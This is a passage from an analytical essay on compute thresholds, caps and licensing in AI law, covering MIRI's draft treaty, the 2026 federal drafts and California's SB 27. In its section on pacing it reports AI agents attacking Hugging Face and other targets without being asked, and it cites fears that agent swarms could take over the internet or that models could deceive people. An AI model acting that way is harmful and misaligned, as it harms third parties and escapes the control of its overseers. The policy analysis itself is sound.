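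The bill could also lead to a halt in AI development in two other ways. The agency would review the permit thresholds every year and correct any that were not "adequate". Mowshowitz objected that the agency should also have to ask whether the thresholds were still necessary, because otherwise the review would tend to make the rules stricter. The president could also declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with the consent of Congress. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights and issue a general moratorium.

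### Plans that announce a cap

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI proposed a 20-year pause. A separate ControlAI policy briefing proposes giving a regulator the power to ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The ban would apply even to models below the regulator's thresholds, so a developer could not avoid it by using less compute.

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, has a subtitle about why and how "we should close the gates" to superintelligence. It proposes limits on inference, the computation used to run AI models, which a training cap leaves unrestricted. Those limits would also require officials to supervise the everyday running of models, which is much more intrusive than checking a few hundred training runs.

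*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that would impose a "global moratorium on dangerous AI development", modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, whose contributors include Joep Meindertsma of the protest movement PauseAI, also proposes chips with tamper-proof limits on how many operations they perform, which would make forbidden training technically infeasible as well as illegal. It suggests that officials could lower a threshold whenever a model reached a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than any earlier model had needed.

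Meindertsma and the other contributors cite the thresholds in the EU AI Act and Biden's executive order as precedents. So people who want a pause do find reporting thresholds useful, as the first-step argument assumes. But they borrowed the idea in 2025, well after European and American officials had set their thresholds, so this is poor evidence of why those officials chose them.

### The bands in MIRI's draft treaty

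The most detailed cap comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four of its drafters, including Barnett, work at MIRI. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that keeps anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades. Their draft treats training runs differently depending on size:

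- Above 10^24 FLOP, countries must prohibit training.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, give officials access to all its code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and officials can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

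The treaty combines a licensing threshold with a cap a hundred times higher. The cap is a tenth of the European threshold, a hundredth of the one in SB 53 and a five-hundredth of the largest known training run. It would have prohibited training even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose this cap because they expected models trained below it with 2025 algorithms to be safe, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They concede that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and call their numbers best guesses.

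Under the draft treaty, officials would assume that anyone who broke these limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, a far harsher presumption than the one in the EU AI Act. A technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, but a company could not get authorisation to train a better general-purpose chatbot.

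Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Since developers had released the weights of many of them, no government could recall every copy. The treaty therefore lets people keep running old models but limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. Without this lower limit, a company could take a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and legally use almost 10^24 more to improve it.

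The treaty sets no schedule for lowering the cap. The technical body's director could change the cap at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The council would start with only the United States and China, and either could veto a change. Officials would test models from the permitted band to learn whether 10^24 FLOP was still a safe limit.

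### Finding and watching the chips

To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility, or declare the facility where it already was. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own that many. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely but would need approval to transfer them. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

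The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could easily do a small training run, but would struggle to finish a forbidden one before the resulting model was out of date.

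Inspectors at the declared facilities would have to distinguish large-scale training from inference, which the treaty allows. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so inspectors could also have operators connect the chips with slow cables. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

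Scher and colleagues acknowledge that although intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. They also assumed that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by being run. That assumption is much shakier for the models of late 2026. If it is wrong, a cap on training would leave a large part of the problem unsolved, and inspectors would also have to check what existing models were being used for.

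### Why the cap comes with limits on research

Scher and colleagues think a cap alone would fail for three reasons, the most predictable of which is that algorithms steadily improve. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The size of cluster that inspectors must watch would fall at the same rate, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. If algorithms instead become ten times more efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's newer best guess, the limit would fall below one H100 in a little over a year.

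Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer design cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery during the treaty could make the cap far too high before officials had time to react. And if researchers found a different approach to AI that needs few specialised chips, a limit on compute would offer little protection.

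The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would sort this research into work that may continue under supervision and work that countries must forbid, including by refusing to fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, could continue.

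To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, follow where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They admit that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. In the United States such restrictions might also be unconstitutional. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government dropped a case that might have led the Supreme Court to rule on whether the law violates freedom of speech.

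If a cap on compute would itself slow the improvement of algorithms, governments might be able to restrict less research. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that it would, but Barnett's count of innovations suggests that it would not. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but include them anyway.

The treaty has no end date. A country could leave with a year's notice but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Members could impose sanctions on any country that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed, and could use sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

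### Testing the charge on caps and licences

| Plan | Number | What happens above it | Are existing models caught? | Does the number fall? | Do its authors call it a pause or halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | None; GPT-4 is the limit | Labs pause for at least six months, or governments impose a moratorium | No | No provision | Yes, a pause |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | None | All large training runs stop | Large clusters shut down | Yes | Yes, an indefinite moratorium |
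| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | Example: 18 months to match GPT-4 | An agency licenses development | Left to the agency | The agency updates it | No, they want to "stabilize" AI development |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | 10^24 FLOP | Registration and monthly tests; permits depend on capability | Exempt from permits | Permit thresholds reviewed every year | No, but a moratorium is among the emergency powers |
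| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Training is forbidden | They may run, with further training limited to 10^23 FLOP | Officials can lower it | Yes, a halt |

Two parts of the charge are correct for the caps: they are meant to stop the training of more capable AI, and Yudkowsky's ceiling or MIRI's treaty would stop it wherever governments enforced either one. A secret project or a country outside the treaty might continue training such models, and Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to work only if governments act soon. The 2023 letter had no legal force, and the labs went on to train larger models.

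These plans openly call for a halt in the title or the opening lines, so the claim of concealment fails for them. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge the main objections to their treaty. They write that it would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, and that governments could abuse some of its provisions to build an authoritarian state. They would be unlikely to publish these objections if they were trying to hide a ban from legislators.

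An appendix to the MIRI paper does help the critics, because it describes how governments might reach the treaty in stages. The United States and China would first share information about AI, then notify each other of training runs above an agreed threshold, and only later negotiate a ban. This is close to the first-step argument, and it comes from people who want the ban. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation, but they also hope that politicians will take smaller steps now because a full agreement lacks support. Their paper is good evidence that some advocates see reporting thresholds as a route to a halt. However, it appeared in November 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, and it isn't evidence that Wiener or the European negotiators saw thresholds that way.

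The licensing plans are harder to judge because their effect would have depended on the decisions of officials who were never appointed. An agency that approved most applications would have delayed new models by a few months, while one that demanded proof of safety would have stopped them. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's bill an "unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need the government's permission before acting. The bill would have required such permission, and Duffield could object to this because the text spells out the permits.

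The center was open about them too. It called the bill "sweeping" in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It named permits, hardware monitoring and emergency powers in the first paragraph of *Model Legislation* (2024), the web page where it published the bill's text. Gladstone was also open about licensing and emergency powers in its executive summary.

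A critic has a better case over what these plans leave out. The bill doesn't set the passing score for a permit or define an extremely high-concern system, and Mowshowitz complained that it avoided saying what it would require by leaving the question to a new agency. A bill like this could come from someone who wanted a halt and feared the reaction, or from someone who did not yet know what a reasonable safety standard would be, as nearly everyone didn't in 2024. The bill's reference to mathematical proofs of alignment makes the second explanation more likely, since any attentive reader could see from it that the most powerful systems might never qualify.

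The concealment claim is therefore slightly stronger for licences than for caps, but only because the licence texts leave more room for doubt. The center's later conduct adds little support for the claim. In October 2024 it supported the Commerce Department's proposed reporting requirements for large training runs, a much milder measure than its own bill. Its website carried that comment on the same page as the bill, so officials could have seen there that the center wanted more than reports.

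## The federal drafts of 2026 and the charge of protecting incumbents

Three drafts of federal AI laws with compute thresholds appeared between June and October 2026. Two House members wrote the first two, and the AI company Anthropic wrote the third. Each revived an older accusation that thresholds protect the largest AI companies from competition. The alleged motive is again hidden, but it is very different from a wish to halt AI.

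### The two House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which matches California's SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also included a duty to report critical safety incidents and a three-year override of state laws on developing AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Neither outlet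 describes any power to block a model.

The two sponsors seem to have had different reasons for the draft bill. LawAI, a legal research group, writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and that Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Neither reason suggests that they wanted to stop AI training. Some safety groups opposed the draft because of the override, and one ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Some supporters openly hoped for more. A favourable review on the forum LessWrong, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, opens by calling the draft "many beneficial first steps".

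On 23 July, the same six members who had released the draft introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, whose history is in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds duties as companies get bigger:

- Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model it releases and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
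- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed outside verifier, which reports on its precautions at least every six months.

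The bill requires verifiers, but not developers, to have a licence. One clause looks like a licensing threshold because it bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete one. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, about $3.7 million a year, which a company with $1 billion of AI spending could easily pay.

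Verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a much easier standard to meet than the mathematical proofs mentioned in the Center for AI Policy's bill. A bad report alone would not stop a model, though a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

A Commerce official could raise the compute threshold and the financial conditions by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the first-step argument were right, since someone planning to turn a reporting rule into a pause would want officials to be able to tighten it. The bill would also override SB 53 and similar state laws, and prevent states from adding new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. That would block the approach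 California's legislators are trying to take with AB 1.

### The power to suspend development

The FRONTIER Act nevertheless gives the government a stronger power to halt frontier models than any threshold law now in force does. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power covers training as well as release, and it applies to every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.

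The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the limits on this power. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but it expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones are crimes.

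A determined Secretary might be able to apply this power very broadly. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, and it must come from one of a few listed causes, such as weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control. A risk can be foreseeable and material without being likely, so an official who feared AI might find that every leading model qualified. Few companies train models this large, so a separate order for each could come close to a pause. But the Secretary would have to renew the orders every three months and defend each one before judges, who could read "imminent" more strictly.

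So the claim about effect has some basis here, and the compute threshold matters to that claim because it determines which models the Secretary can suspend. The claim of concealment has almost no basis, since the sponsors describe the suspension power in the first sentence of their summary of section 8.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately among lawmakers. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, responded that the draft translated the company's June policy framework into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

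In that framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, protect the models against theft and engage independent evaluators. The framework also listed several ways for a government to block the release of dangerous models, some without going to court first.

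The October draft was more cautious. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to stop a model and make its own detailed case. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

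| Draft | Compute threshold | Company size for the main duties | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports | None described by Axios or Roll Call |
| FRONTIER Act, July | 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | Safety framework, yearly audit; outside verifier for the largest | Commerce can suspend development or use for 45 or 90 days, renewable |
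| Anthropic's draft, October | 10^25 | In the June framework, over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Outside evaluation, security | A court can block a model at Commerce's request |

Safety advocates were furious. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, was "viscerally angry" and thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would revise the draft. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws needed work, and wrote that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

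A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for slower AI development. Cimino said openly that the company was still working out whether and how such ideas could become legislation. The draft he was defending would have made it harder to stop AI development, so it seems unlikely that Anthropic intended the bill as a hidden way to halt it.

### Would a 10^25 threshold catch startups?

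The day after the leak, David Sacks wrote in a post, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduces in part, that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but he predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes, he put the 10^25 FLOP threshold about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP he associated with leading models. The largest run in Epoch AI's database used 50 times as much compute as the threshold, so 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier on either figure.

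Training at this scale is also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a 10^26 run in 2024 implies about $7 million for a 10^25 run. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the costs fall as follows.

| Year | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7 million | $70 million |
| 2026 | $3.4 million | $34 million |
| 2028 | $1.7 million | $17 million |
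| 2030 | $0.8 million | $8 million |

These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can easily cost more than the final run. They still support the first half of Sacks's argument. A well-funded startup can afford a run of this size today, and many small companies could by 2030. Dozens of models had already passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, though a few large labs built many of them.

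The conditions on revenue and spending weaken the second half of the argument. A startup that spent $3.4 million on a training run would have far less than $500 million in AI revenue. A company that spent $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for about 290 such runs. These limits don't fall when chips get cheaper, and Anthropic proposed adjusting the revenue figure for inflation. Sacks was wrong about startups if the October draft kept the framework's conditions, but largely right if it dropped them.

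A stronger version of his objection concerns established companies. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, more of them will earn $500 million a year from it, and some will train their own models. A maker of accounting software could then have the same duties as OpenAI even if its model were years behind the frontier. That would be a real burden, though not on startups. The reviewers could correct the problem, if they wanted to, in the framework's annual review of the criteria.

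The objection fits the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier better. That tier has no revenue or spending condition, so a startup with a single 10^26 run, costing perhaps $34 million in 2026, would have to publish reports or risk fines of up to $1 million a day. As worded, the bill may even cover a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model, because it counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications. But the basic duties are light, and officials could raise the threshold as training gets cheaper.

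### Who gains from the rules

Critics who think thresholds serve the largest labs usually start from fixed costs. Suppose an evaluation programme costs $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year and 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. The richer company might support a rule requiring such evaluations because it would hurt a smaller rival more.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) applied a broader version of this argument to Amodei's pacing proposals. He argued that Amodei had consistently called for regulation, but only of a kind that gave Anthropic "a comparative advantage within the industry", such as making its own testing practices compulsory for everyone. Karpf thought Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he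 warned that good intentions are "easily warped". If he is right, a company could shape regulation to suit itself without its leaders hiding anything.

Supporters of the House bill reply that its heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, described it as covering "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. This is a good answer to the simple charge that the bill protects incumbents, since having to hire a verifier puts the largest companies at a disadvantage to everyone else. It is less convincing for companies just below a size limit, which would take on new costs as they caught up with the leaders.

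The audit rules in Anthropic's draft also make it poor evidence for the incumbency charge. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Such audits would be bad for safety, but they wouldn't keep many competitors out. Hashim and Mowshowitz suspect that Anthropic instead wanted to protect itself from the government. The demanding court procedure and the override of state law fit this explanation well, and they would protect Anthropic's rivals too.

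The same person would rarely want both to protect incumbents and to pause AI development, because a compute cap would stop the leading labs' own training runs first. A cap might preserve a leading lab's advantage for a while, but its rivals could train up to the same limit and would probably catch up in time. Someone who wanted to protect a leading lab would therefore draft rules that were expensive for small companies and gave officials little power over large ones, while someone who wanted a halt would give officials broad, easily used powers to stop training.

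Supporters of the same bill could still have different motives, as happens with other kinds of regulation. A lab might back a threshold because it expected to handle the paperwork better than its rivals, while a campaigner might back it as a step towards a pause. But the two groups would disagree about how easily the government should be able to stop a model, and in October 2026 they did, publicly and angrily. That quarrel makes a secret agreement between Anthropic and the advocates of a pause look unlikely.

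Not everyone who wants such rules comes from the safety movement. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing their own bill. Cruz, who had accused Biden of setting out to discourage AI innovation, wrote that the bill would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks.

### A model withdrawn without a threshold

On 12 June, while Congress was discussing compute thresholds, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models without relying on a threshold. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

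In October, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Lawfare also pointed out that OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that have seen a competitor lose its best products have good reason to treat such a request as an order. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to block models quickly, called the first use of this power "terrible" and "ad hoc", and thought it had done lasting damage to relations with allies.

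The export controls restricted access to finished models, so they did not pause training. They were still a more drastic intervention than anything officials have done under a compute threshold, and they came from an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting rule. A critic worried about officials stopping AI development should therefore be at least as concerned about general national security powers as about FLOP counts.

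The two later drafts treat those powers differently. Cimino wrote that Anthropic's bill would leave export controls in place, which is surprising if its main purpose was to prevent a repeat of what happened in June. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave that reason for a withdrawal would need a written finding for anything longer than 45 days, and would have to defend it in court if the company objected. Officials might still be able to use export controls if they gave a different national security reason.

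## California's SB 27 and the open campaign to slow AI

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in California on 7 December 2026. The bill would limit how fast the largest companies can develop AI, and its supporters openly want it to. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* described it as a bill "to slow down advancements". The sponsors of SB 1047 and of the federal drafts never described their bills that way. Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27, writes that such a bill would have been well outside the range of acceptable opinion even a year earlier.

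### How slowing AI became a public aim

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI labs signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. Their own employers would have to slow down, so critics could not easily attribute the letter to outsiders who disliked the industry.

Amodei took up the phrase in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

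His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to allow this regardless of what its rivals did. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei distinguishes pacing from a pause, writing that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. Models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares working on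 their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two now would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He then outlines a law with five elements. It would require companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pace AI progress more generally. Anthropic's leaked October draft had left pacing for later.

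One of the speed limits is a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14, less than a quarter of his minimum. Critics can fairly point to that gap. A company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that don't, which is a good reason for a common rule, but with such a short wait, Anthropic has so far given up little ground.

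Sacks remarked that the labs should stop pretending to need anyone's permission, and Anthropic needed none to go ahead with its 14-day wait and its evaluators. But Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals in which competitors agree to hold back a product.

The Trump administration has accepted part of this programme. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the administration has also moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits the speed of development.

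Critics in China called the pacing campaign a Cold War tactic. They too alleged an ulterior motive, but it was to hold China back, not to stop AI. Amodei's plan gives them some grounds, because it calls for both safety talks with China and continued export controls, and he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says all this openly in the essays. It is also hard to reconcile with a hidden pause, since someone who wants America to stay ahead of China has a strong reason not to let American labs stop.

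### What SB 27 would require

The bill is called the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Its sponsors are California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the bill's terms in *Analyzing SB 27*. They work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down.

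The main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay. Becker said this would cover the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), but he did not name them.

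| Provision | What the bill says | Still blank |
|---|---|---|
| Research cap | From 1 April 2027, only a set share of a company's computing power may go to frontier AI research and development | The share |
| Waiting period | From 1 April 2027, a company may not use a new frontier model for AI research until a set time after its weights last changed | The length |
| State powers | From July 2027, the emergency-services office may limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing for safety | Any limits would come later |
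| Verification | From 1 October 2028, independent evaluators check the companies' reports | None |
| Fines | Up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day | The percentage |

The research cap covers training, experiments and the AI agents that help with research. Unlike the compute caps in MIRI's treaty and similar plans, it doesn't limit the size of a single training run. If the legislature set the cap at 15% of each company's computing, one with a million chips could use 150,000 of them for research, and could put them all into one training run. If it bought another million chips, it could use 300,000, so research could grow as fast as the company's total computing. But because training counts as research, a cap of zero would halt AI development completely.

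The waiting period instead restricts how a company uses a new model in its own frontier research. If a company finished a model on 1 May and the wait was 60 days, it could immediately sell the model to customers, test it, keep training it and use it for safety work. Until 30 June, however, it could not use the model to automate its frontier research, or use its output to significantly improve how it designs and trains frontier models. If the company adjusted the weights on 1 June, the wait would start again and last until 31 July.

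The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, would have the broadest powers. It would review and adjust the cap and the wait every quarter, and it could restrict the use of AI to automate AI research or delay a company's internal use of new models, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that the office might set speed limits on capabilities and even absolute limits.

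An absolute limit would be a pause at whatever level the office chose, so this part of SB 27 comes closest to one. The office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Even so, the trigger is looser than the FRONTIER Act's, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk from a particular model. California's office could act because AI in general was advancing too fast for developers to keep control of it.

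Companies would also publish monthly reports on what their frontier models can do and how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers. The reports would include employee surveys on topics such as how much AI speeds up their work. For the first 18 months of the research cap, nobody outside a company would have to verify its figures, and Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator could not audit those figures during that time. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, through fines and court orders, and it contains no criminal penalties.

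On the same day, legislators introduced SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. It appears to be state senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which Focal News says would temporarily pause the development of technology for recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also reports that lawmakers proposed a "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence". SB 11 is therefore narrower than the pause that the 2023 letter called for, but it would stop the work it covers, whereas Becker's bill would let companies continue that work with less computing power and older models.

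### How much slower AI might become

Supporters of pacing estimate from modelling that a research cap of 15% would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by about a year. Another of their estimates is that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Lifland and colleagues, who analyse both mechanisms, think SB 27 might provide "a year or so" of extra time and call that quite optimistic.

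Lifland and colleagues want SB 27 to pass. They advised the Secure AI Project about the bill, are still in talks with the group, and have promoted both mechanisms since August. People who want a slowdown may be too ready to believe that a policy would produce one, but Lifland and colleagues also published a long list of ways SB 27 could fail.

The effect of the research cap depends heavily on the share of its computing a company uses for research today. If the share is 60%, a cap of 15% cuts research computing to a quarter of its current level. If the company's total computing power then grows 2.6-fold a year, the growth in capacity that Epoch AI reported in November, its research computing would return to the old level after about 17 months. If the share is only 30%, the same cap would cut research computing in half, and the company would recover in about nine months. An estimate of about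 a year is plausible on this rough arithmetic. But progress need not fall as much as computing does, since researchers would drop their least promising experiments first and could still think up new methods.

The estimate for the 60-day waiting period is 126 days, more than twice the wait itself. This is possible because the wait applies again to each generation of models. A slightly worse model does the research for the next one, which then arrives late and also has to wait.

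A simple calculation shows how the losses build up. Suppose that AI does all AI research, and that capability A grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the models researchers may use. Without a wait, growth at time t is r × A(t), where r is a constant, so capability doubles at regular intervals. With a wait of L days, researchers must use older models, and growth is r × A(t − L). Capability still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate s, which satisfies

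s = r × e^(−sL)

Solving this for a 60-day wait gives the following.

| Doubling time without a wait | Doubling time with a 60-day wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 405 days | 11% |
| 180 days | 218 days | 21% |
| 60 days | 94 days | 56% |
| 30 days | 60 days | 100% |
| 10 days | 34 days | 240% |

The wait has little effect while AI improves slowly and a large effect once it improves fast. Lifland and colleagues likewise think the research cap would have a strong immediate effect, while the waiting period would do more after AI had taken over most of the research. In this calculation, the wait never stops progress, however fast AI would otherwise improve. Human researchers reduce its effect further, because they do not have to wait 60 days before starting work.

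The forecast delay therefore depends on how soon the forecasters expect AI to automate its own development. Lifland and colleagues expect this very soon. One of them gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by May 2027, a month after the bill's limits would start, and the others give dates later that year. The limits might come too late to achieve much if they are right, but if automation is ten years away, a 60-day wait would barely slow AI for most of that time. The bill would have the most impact if it took effect shortly before AI research sped up sharply, and nobody can be confident of getting that timing right.

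### The exemption below 10^25 FLOP

The estimates also assume that companies don't get around the limits with smaller models. SB 27's waiting period applies only to frontier models, which the bill defines as models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could train a new model with slightly less compute and use it for research the same day.

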